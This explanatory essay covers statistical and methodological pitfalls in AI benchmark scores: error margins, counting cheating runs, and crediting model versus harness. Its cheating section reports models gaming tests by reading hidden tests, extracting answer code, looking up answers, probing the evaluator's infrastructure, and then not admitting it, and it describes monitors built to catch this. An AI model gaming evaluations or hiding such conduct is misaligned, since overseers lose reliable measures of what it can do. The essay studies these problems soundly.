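The testers also made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets or a different agent set-up. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how often Astra solved each problem across all attempts, including those in the scored run:

| Problem | Solved | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
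| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once, or 7%. This isn't a pass@k score for any k, because the problems received different numbers of attempts and different budgets. Adamczewski and Bloom also left out attempts that ended early because of infrastructure failures. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the scored run. Quoting "5 of 68" without the cost makes Astra look more than twice as successful as it was under the benchmark's rules.

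The score of 2 looks repeatable under those rules. Problems 74 and 126 are the only ones Astra ever solved for less than $300, and it solved both every time.

Even the total of 68 depends on what is counted. The set covers 65 of the numbered problems on Bloom's website, because one problem has two parts and another appears as three statements. The problem with three statements asks how many colours are needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7. The benchmark has a statement for each, so a proof that the answer is 5 would settle all three.

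Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. That count includes solutions by anyone, human or machine, so 17 out of 68 isn't any system's success rate. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI sensibly lists these outside solutions separately from its own runs.

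### How far a score could be off by chance

A system that passes 70 of 100 tasks might have passed 65 or 75 if the benchmark's authors had written a different hundred. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a huge imaginary pool of similar ones. The score is then an estimate of how the system would do on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical size of the estimate's error. For n tasks with one run each and a score of p,

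standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 70% on 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors above and below the score gives a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 79%. The 95% is the share of intervals calculated this way that would contain the true value.

Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings on GPQA-Diamond, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences weren't statistically significant. A score of 77% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

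Repeated runs of the same tasks reduce the margin of error less than the same number of runs on new tasks would. In the made-up example at the start, the engineers had 380 completed runs of 95 tasks. If they put n = 380 into the formula, they get a standard error of 2.4 points, which is too small. Four runs of one task aren't four independent pieces of evidence, because if the task is too hard for the model, the model will probably fail it every time. Miller's solution is to average the runs of each task and then calculate the standard error from the 95 averages. With the numbers in the example's table, that comes to 3.8 points, so the 95% margin is about 7.5 points instead of 4.6. Running each task a thousand times would only reduce the standard error to about 3.5 points, since most of the uncertainty comes from having just 95 tasks.

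Tasks can be related to one another as well. MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics, contains the same 250 questions in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a question in French will probably struggle with it in German too. Statisticians call a group of related questions a cluster, and Miller's formula for clustered standard errors allows for the similarities within each one. Using results from Anthropic's models, he found that the correct standard error was almost twice the simple one for MGSM and three times the simple one for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Seven problems in the Erdős set also form a cluster. They concern one type of number set, and Bloom acknowledges that a single new insight could conceivably solve them all.

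Published margins often leave this out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. At that rate, the correct margins would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

The margin of error also depends on what is being measured. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, how well a system does on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. As a measure of benchmark accuracy, the engineers' 70% has a margin of about 3 points, because the only uncertainty is how the model would do on another run of the same 95 tasks. As a measure of generalized accuracy, it has the full margin of 7.5 points. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark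 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company choosing a programming assistant needs to know generalized accuracy, because it will use the assistant to write its own programs.

NIST also recommends considering a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system together. When NIST tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks, it often gave narrower intervals than simple averages. The method requires more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

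Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. At the lowest setting, the model always gets right a true-or-false question that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one that it used to get right 40% of the time. Repeated runs now agree, but the differences between questions have grown. In Miller's example, this triples the part of the variance that repeated runs cannot remove.

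### Comparing two systems

When two systems attempt the same tasks, comparing only their totals discards useful information. Suppose system A passes 70 of 100 tasks and system B passes 62. If the two scores are treated as independent, A's 8-point lead has a margin of error of 13 points, so it could easily be luck. But suppose both systems passed the same 60 tasks and failed the same 28. Of the remaining 12, A passed ten and B passed two. Calculating the standard error from the differences on each task cuts the margin to about 7 points, and the lead is then unlikely to be luck.

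Miller calls this paired analysis and recommends it wherever possible. It works because the same tasks tend to be hard for different systems, and it requires no extra runs. But it needs the results for each task, which a launch post that gives only two percentages doesn't provide.

Pairing tasks doesn't help with AISI's range, which is a single task with ten runs for each model. The standard formula is also unreliable with so few runs. An exact method can be used instead to find which true success rates could plausibly have produced the result. A model with a true rate of 6.7% on The Last Ones would finish three or more times in ten runs only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65.2% would finish three or fewer times just as rarely. The 95% interval for 3 out of 10 is therefore about 7% to 65%. For 6 out of 10, it is about 26% to 88%.

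The two intervals overlap a great deal, but overlap alone doesn't settle whether there is a real difference. A direct test is to write the 20 outcomes on cards, nine of them marked "finished", and deal them at random into two piles of ten. Over many deals, the piles will differ by three or more finishes 37% of the time. A difference as large as the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview would be quite common even if the versions were equally good. The same is true of the newer version's lead over GPT-5.5, which also finished 3 times out of 10. If two models' true finish rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need between 40 and 50 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

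Ten runs are enough to show that Mythos Preview can take over this network without help and that its success wasn't a one-in-a-hundred fluke, but not that the newer version is twice as good. AISI has other evidence that the model improved, since the earlier version couldn't complete Cooling Tower and the newer one finished it three times.

The number of steps completed gives more information than a yes-or-no result, but ten runs of 32 steps aren't 320 independent trials, because a model that gets stuck early misses every later step. AISI's chart of average steps includes a shaded band for each model, which runs from the model's worst attempt to its best. This band isn't a margin of error, because it can only widen as AISI adds runs, while a confidence interval usually narrows.

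### When the count is zero

If a system completes 100 runs without a failure, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero, as though failure were impossible. It is better to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making the result surprising. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in 100 runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. A perfect record is therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%, and a company that used the system 10,000 times a day could have almost 300 failures daily. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of runs, so it takes about 3,000 perfect runs to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

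The runs have to be independent for this to work. Ten runs of each of ten tasks also make 100 runs, but if each task either always works or always fails, the evaluator has effectively made only ten observations. With ten perfect results, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 26%. AISI has this problem with its longest cyber tasks, because only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, but six perfect results are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% on tasks of that length, and running the same six again wouldn't change that.

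The same arithmetic applies to successes. A score of 0 out of 68 on the Erdős problems is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.3%, which is higher than Astra's 2.9%. If the two solutions had been distributed at random across the five models' 340 attempts, one model would have had both about a fifth of the time. So the scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better than the others.

The repeated attempts are much stronger evidence. After its scored run, Astra tried problem 74 five more times and problem 126 three more times, and succeeded all eight times. The other four models tried each problem once and failed all eight attempts. Astra's agent set-up varied between attempts, but eight successes against eight failures are very hard to attribute to chance.

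Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the problems, about three each, and never solved any of them. Three failures are weak evidence about any one problem, because Astra could have a 60% chance of solving it and still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. But since all 172 attempts failed, its average chance of success on these problems is probably below 2%.

### Errors that more runs cannot reduce

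These margins cover only sampling error, which comes from testing a limited number of tasks or runs. A larger sample does not reduce other errors. The imperfect grader described earlier gave a score of 58% to a system that was right 60% of the time. After a million runs, the score would still be 58%, with a margin of error close to zero.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the testing machine's operating system or Python version. On the wrong machine, a correct patch might fail every time, and an evaluator who ran it a hundred times would wrongly conclude, with great confidence, that the system can't do the task.

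Claude Opus 5 tops Vals AI's list at 97.0%, with a sampling margin of about 1.5 points. It failed 15 of the 500 tasks. But OpenAI's audit found serious faults in 82 tasks, so unless someone has repaired them since, Claude Opus 5 passed at least 67 faulty ones. Whether it guessed what those tests required or remembered the answers, the same thing could happen on every run, and the sampling margin doesn't account for that.

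AISI's estimates of time horizons on cyber tasks are subject to both sampling error and systematic error. To measure sampling error, AISI recalculates each time horizon 1,000 times from random selections of its tasks and runs, and reports how much the results vary. This doesn't reveal errors in the task lengths. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. If the experts' estimates are too long, the time horizons are too. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and says that this understates what the newest models can do.

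## Runs in which the system breaks the rules of the test

Repeating a test doesn't correct the result when a system gets the right answer by copying it. NIST cites several cases. Scale AI, a company that tests other developers' models, caught models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. When it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Users of SWE-bench Verified found agents searching a project's saved history for later changes to the code.

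Evaluators call it cheating when a system breaks the rules of a test, though they differ somewhat on what counts as cheating. A score can change greatly depending on how they treat those runs.

### What counts as cheating

In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* applies the word to any prohibited or out-of-scope action that a model takes to reach its goal by an unintended shortcut. AISI also counts attempts that fail.

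NIST's definition of cheating is the widest. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes how NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old transcripts for cheating. The definition depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, so a solution can count as cheating even if it breaks no written rule.

Suppose a model looks up a puzzle's answer online when the instructions don't mention the internet. NIST would call that cheating. Under the other two definitions, that depends on whether the evaluator considers the open connection a bug or the internet out of scope. CAISI discovered this gap in its own testing, where it had never told models not to look up answers to Cybench, a set of security puzzles.

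All of these definitions cover a better result obtained by a route that the task forbids or its designers didn't intend, whatever the model's motive, so a model can cheat through an honest misunderstanding. When AISI asked models about actions it had classified as cheating, the models often described the actions as allowed, and AISI thinks some may have genuinely misunderstood. A misunderstanding matters for judging the model's conduct but not for the score, because the result still doesn't show that the model can do the task in the intended way.

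Cheating can be hard to tell from ingenuity, because task writers may not foresee every good solution. CAISI had this problem with CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks software through a known vulnerability. The old instructions barred models from looking up "any additional information" about the vulnerability. Taken literally, that could rule out downloading the software's source code, which human researchers often do and which CAISI considered reasonable. The new instructions allow the source code but not published analyses or attack code. They also require the model to use the vulnerability described, so disabling the target by a generic method counts as a failure.

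CAISI also treats it as legitimate to consult an online database of factored numbers while solving a code-breaking puzzle. A professional could do the same in real work, but would have no published answer to look up. Asking whether a method would work outside the test is a good way to tell ingenuity from cheating. But evaluators should decide as far as they can beforehand which methods are allowed, because if they decide only after seeing the results, they can dismiss any surprising success as a violation.

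### Three scores from the same 100 runs

Suppose a system makes 100 runs. It succeeds honestly in 50, fails honestly in 30 and cheats its way to a pass in 20. The score depends on how the evaluator treats the 20 cheating runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Discard them | 50 of 80 | 62.5% |
| Count them as successes | 70 of 100 | 70% |

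To calculate how often the system succeeds without the shortcut, the evaluator would need to know how many of the 20 runs would have succeeded without it. The rate is 50% if none would have and 70% if all would have. Discarding the 20 runs amounts to assuming that 62.5% of them would have succeeded, the same share as in the other 80.

That assumption is wrong if the system cheats mostly on hard tasks. Suppose half the runs were on easy tasks and half on hard ones:

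| | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 runs on easy tasks | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| 50 runs on hard tasks | 6 | 24 | 20 |

When the system worked honestly on hard tasks, it succeeded in 6 of 30 runs, or 20%. At that rate, it would have succeeded in 4 of the 20 runs in which it cheated, giving an overall score of 54% without cheating. Discarding the cheating runs gives a higher score, 62.5%, because all the discarded runs were on hard tasks.

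Even 54% may be too high, since a system might cheat because it is already stuck. AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible task, and the model kept trying to cheat. It even ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. One case doesn't establish a pattern, but if every cheating run involved a system that had already failed to solve the task legitimately, the correct score would be 50%.

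A rival that is equally able but never cheats scores 54%. The cheating system scores higher than this rival if the evaluator discards the cheating runs or counts them as successes, but four points lower if the evaluator counts them as failures. NIST makes a similar point about fairness, that loopholes in effect penalise models that follow the intent of their instructions more closely.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

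The choice between these treatments matters even more for a time horizon, because METR has to fit a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. One slow person affects this mean less than they would affect an ordinary average. For example, times of 1, 1 and 8 hours have a geometric mean of 2 hours and an ordinary average of 3 hours 20 minutes.

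The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to its successes and failures. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen. It can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of success), and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model has an 89% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 32-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is 2 hours.

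The 50% success rate used to define a time horizon is an average over tasks that can differ a lot. GPT-5, for example, has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR can't pin down the upper end of the curve without tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that after Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

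A simplified calculation shows how much the time horizon depends on those few tasks. Suppose b is 1 and the only evidence is a model's success rate on 16-hour tasks. A rate of 40% gives a time horizon of about 11 hours, and a rate of 90% gives 144 hours. Five tasks with six runs each make 30 runs, so reclassifying 15 of them as successes would produce the whole increase. METR's actual calculation uses all the tasks and estimates b as well, but its result also depends heavily on those few tasks.

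### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated its time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
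|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. By comparison, METR (2026) reported that correcting an error in its statistical model lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. This is an extreme version of the bias in the example above, and it explains the implausible upper limit of 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. The interval for the usual rule looks more plausible, but it doesn't account for uncertainty about the rule itself. It excludes the 71-hour estimate that METR got from the same data by discarding the runs.

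GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking also depends on how these runs are counted. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had put at 16 hours or more. With either of the other estimates, GPT-5.6 Sol might rank above both.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of what the model can do. It also regards all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks, which would rule out the two higher estimates even without the cheating. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than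 one based on a successful test would have been.

### Finding the runs

Evaluators can only apply a rule to the cheating they find. If reviewers in the example of 100 runs had noticed only 15 of the 20 cheating runs, the other five would have counted as successes and the score would have been 55% instead of 50%. METR's 11.3 hours could be too high for the same reason. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review them before anyone changes a score.

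AISI studied how often five models cheat. In its cyber tests, a model has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers by breaking into a simulated system, and the rules limit what it may attack. AISI didn't prompt the models to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The rates for the others were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

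If each model had 475 independent runs, the difference between two of these rates has a margin of error of about 4 points. GPT-5.4's lead over Mythos Preview is larger than that, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a record rate in METR's tests but didn't stand out in AISI's. METR believes the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so a rate from one set of tests may not apply to another.

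These rates come from an automated monitor, a language model that reads each run's reasoning and actions and labels any cheating. AISI calls the figures lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If it caught 80% of cheating runs and never raised a false alarm, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 17.6%. But if it also flagged 5% of honest runs, the true rate would be about 12%, which is below the reported rate. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, so "lower bounds" is probably a fair description, but it holds only if few false alarms remain.

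AISI estimated how much cheating the monitor misses by testing it on cases that people had found. Neither that estimate nor the monitor's results can account for cheating too subtle for either people or the monitor to notice.

The rates also describe attempts to cheat, which may gain the model nothing. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to check that cheating hasn't inflated the capability results it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has got away with cheating in those results.

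When asked, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their visible reasoning, the text that a model writes while working out what to do, wasn't reliable evidence either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model itself determines how much it writes before each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. In one run, its reasoning discussed whether a certain tool was against the rules, and the model then took a different prohibited action.

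CAISI has published advice on building a better monitor. CAISI began with reviewer models that flagged far too much, such as every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then sorted the real cases from the false alarms, and CAISI used their decisions to refine the reviewers' instructions. Combining several reviewer models made the results steadier, and their disagreements helped CAISI find unclear rules. The reviewers were also more reliable when given the intended solution for comparison.

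It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no such trend. But NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more often. The type of task may explain the difference, since even a strong model can't pass an impossible task without cheating.

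### Why count cheating as failure?

The case for METR's usual rule starts from the purpose of a score, which is to measure how often a system solves problems under the tasks' conditions. If the task is to repair a program without seeing the hidden tests, a repair copied from those tests doesn't meet the conditions, so the run isn't a success.

When a system cheats on a run, the evaluator must either count the run as a failure or leave it out. Leaving out a run that crashed because of a power cut can be reasonable, but cheating is part of the system's behaviour. If evaluators leave out cheating runs, the system's behaviour determines which tasks count towards its score, and its hardest tasks can drop out. Counting these runs as failures keeps every task in the denominator, so every system is scored on the same tasks.

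This argument is convincing if the question is how often a system does the job as instructed, which is what most customers want to know. It is weaker if the question is what the system is capable of, because a system that cheated might have succeeded without cheating. A model that finds the answer file in its first minute may never have tried the problem. In the example, 50% is a fair account of what the system did, but using it as an estimate of ability means assuming that all 20 cheating runs would otherwise have failed.

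An estimate that is too low can be dangerous when the test is meant to warn about risky abilities. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol had that purpose, and a reader who took the 11.3-hour estimate as an upper limit could be badly misled. Cheating can also demonstrate a risky ability. A model that breaks into a machine outside a cyber exercise fails the exercise, but the break-in is some evidence of its hacking skill.

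Counting cheating as failure also lowers a system's score when legitimate runs are wrongly flagged. If 5 of the 20 flagged runs had used clever but legitimate methods, the honest score would be at least 55%, and the system would wrongly lose five points. Under this rule, someone needs to check the flagged runs carefully before changing their scores.

### Repairing the task or publishing every figure

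When there is time, the best solution is to close the loophole and run the task again, so that the evaluator doesn't have to guess what would have happened. But the evaluator should repeat every earlier run of the task, including those that failed without cheating. If the system cheats when it is stuck, repeating only the cheating runs gives it a second chance at problems it has already failed, just as retrying ordinary failures would. Other systems being compared with it should also be rerun on the repaired task.

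Repairs have drawbacks. Blocking the internet prevents a model from looking up answers, but can also stop it from installing software or reading documentation that a person would use. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline but allow software installation and a list of approved websites in its cyber tests. A repaired task may also have another loophole, as Wang and colleagues found when their program broke several benchmarks again after each round of repairs. METR already needs one to two weeks for a normal time-horizon evaluation, and AISI warns that faster release schedules could leave outside testers too little time to check for cheating.

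When it is too late for repairs, CAISI suggests discarding cheating runs if they are rare and marking them as failures if they are common. With one cheating run in 100, the choice makes little difference. If the other 99 include 50 successes, the score is 50.5% if the cheating run is discarded and 50% if it is marked as a failure. But cheating can be rare overall and still affect most of the runs on a few important tasks. METR has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so discarding 30 runs out of more than a thousand could remove nearly all its evidence about long tasks.

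Publishing all the figures, as METR did, shows readers how much the rule matters. They can ignore the choice of rule if the scores are 50%, 50.5% and 51%, but if the time horizons are 11, 71 and over 270 hours, they know that the test hasn't measured the model's ability. But people can also quote whichever figure suits them. It is better to choose the main rule before the test, preferably counting cheating as failure, and to publish the number of cheating runs and the results under the other rules next to the main score.

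None of this makes up for a shortage of long tasks. METR has since added some in its capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. With more long tasks, a few disputed runs should have less influence on a time horizon.

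For one of the open-ended tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. A model can't pass a task like this by finding a hidden answer, though it could still try to mislead the people who judge its work.

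## Crediting a score to the model or to the tools around it

Once evaluators have decided which runs count as successes, they still have to say what produced those successes. They test a model together with the tools around it, though headlines usually credit the model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A score belongs to the whole combination of the model, the harness with its tools, the reasoning effort, the budget (the money, time, tokens or actions allowed for each run), any safeguards that refuse or redirect requests, the service provider (the company whose computers run the model) and any people who help during a run. The model's name can also be ambiguous. For example, OpenAI tested a preview version of o3 and later released a different one. To credit one part of the combination, someone has to change that part, keep the others fixed and measure the difference.

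### How much the other parts can matter

Switching harnesses changed one model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15% (apparently percentage points). Epoch AI considers the harness the biggest single influence on agent test scores, and finds that it matters most for weaker models.

The interface (API) through which a harness sends requests to the model also affects the score, according to developers' own figures. OpenAI, quoted by Epoch AI, reports a difference of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer API. MiniMax reports a gap of 23 percentage points between two interfaces on tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user.

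Service providers matter most for open models, because many companies host the same model. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else the same, and every model's results differed between providers. Some providers rejected requests because they had too many, and others returned empty answers. When OpenRouter forwarded requests for one of OpenAI's open models to Amazon Bedrock, the reasoning setting never reached Bedrock, so the model performed the same at all three levels of effort. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help the model. Providers also had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, so early scores for a new open model may be too low.

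A tight budget can hold back one system more than another. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, includes a test of attacks on 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra scored 39.0%, about 7 times Sol's first score but only about 3.4 times its second.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that built it, tests commercial models on "semi-private" games, which it keeps unpublished but has to send to their developers' servers during a test. The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. The ratio of human to system actions is squared, so a system that takes twice as many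 actions as the human baseline gets 25% for that level. A score of 63% could therefore mean that a system completed every level with about a quarter more actions than people need, or that it failed some levels.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every developer's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which means summarising a long conversation to make room for more.

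ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra's two headline scores, 62.7% at "max" effort and 99.9% at "high" effort, also came from different harnesses. Changing only the harness adds between 35.9 and 80.5 points, depending on the effort level, so the Provider Adapter's contribution can only be given for a specific effort level.

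The effect of effort depends just as much on the harness. Raising effort from "low" to "max" adds 45.2 points with the Standard harness and 0.6 with the Provider Adapter, partly because a system that already scores 98% has almost no room to improve. More effort also made the runs cheaper in most cases, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves. Between "none" and "max", the cost fell from $49,791 to $26,098 with the Standard harness and from $23,457 to $17,332 with the Provider Adapter.

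ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may well be chance. Its testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but all twelve of these runs cost more, so the policy limit was not their actual budget.

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between developers. OpenAI's launch post says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and its results table lists this score beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, which changes two settings to better match real-world use, and that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

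The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread, including in the site's own launch coverage. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Some headlines also described the score as a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, does not claim that Astra is AGI.

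Even with the same harness, Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 depends partly on the effort setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the model attempted ARC-AGI-3 only at "high" effort because the testing window was short. Astra's Standard score at "high" was 54.8%, which reduces its lead from 32.5 points to 24.6. This comparison is still inexact, because two developers' "high" settings may not mean the same amount of reasoning.

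ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the Provider Adapter run. By 20 November 2026, five later models had scored above 96%. People who read down the column of scores to measure progress could therefore easily repeat the mistake.

ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but this was with the Provider Adapter. That harness may be the fairer one for comparing a model with people, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago. A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and points out that the human players had no code interpreter or scratch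 pad. Astra deserves credit for writing the tools, but it couldn't have used them in the other two harnesses.

### Separating the model from the harness

To find out what each part contributes, an evaluator can test two models with two harnesses and keep everything else the same. Suppose the four tests give these made-up scores:

| | Basic harness | Harness with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 30% |
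| Newer model | 40% | 80% |

Adding the memory raises the older model's score by 10 points and the newer model's by 40, perhaps because only the newer model writes useful notes. The newer model scores 20 points higher than the older one with the basic harness and 50 points higher with the memory.

Suppose the developer announces that its score has risen from 20% to 80%, and someone asks how much of the 60-point gain is due to the model. Changing the model first would have raised the score from 20% to 40%, so the model would get a third of the credit. Changing the harness first would have raised the score to 30%, and the new model would then have added the remaining 50 points, so it would get five-sixths of the credit.

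Both calculations are correct, and the results don't favour either one. The newer model alone adds 20 points and the memory alone adds 10. The remaining 30 points appear only when the two are combined, which statisticians call an interaction. Averaging the two orders gives a single answer, with 35 points credited to the model and 25 to the memory, but it splits the 30 shared points equally by convention rather than by anything the tests measured.

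If the newer model had scored 50% with the memory, there would be no interaction. The model would add 20 points and the harness 10, whichever was changed first, and it would make sense to credit the model with two-thirds of the gain.

Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring a single score, because the interaction is calculated from four scores that each vary by chance. If each test has 100 tasks and the results are independent, each score in the table has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, while the 30-point interaction has a margin of about 17 points. Comparing the results task by task could narrow that margin.

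For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the figures given so far fill three of the four cells:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | missing |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The total gain is 92.1 points. If the model changes first, Astra accounts for 54.9 points, and the harness and the change in effort together account for the other 37.2. Calculating the split in the other order requires Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the same games.

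OpenAI ran a similar experiment on the games ARC Prize has published. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) describes how the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

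If the same 25-point gain applied to the semi-private games, Sol would score about 33% with the Provider Adapter, and replacing Sol with Astra would account for 67 points instead of 55. This is only a guess, because the two sets of games differ. ARC Prize's policy describes the public games as harder for AI systems, but Sol scored higher on them than on the semi-private ones.

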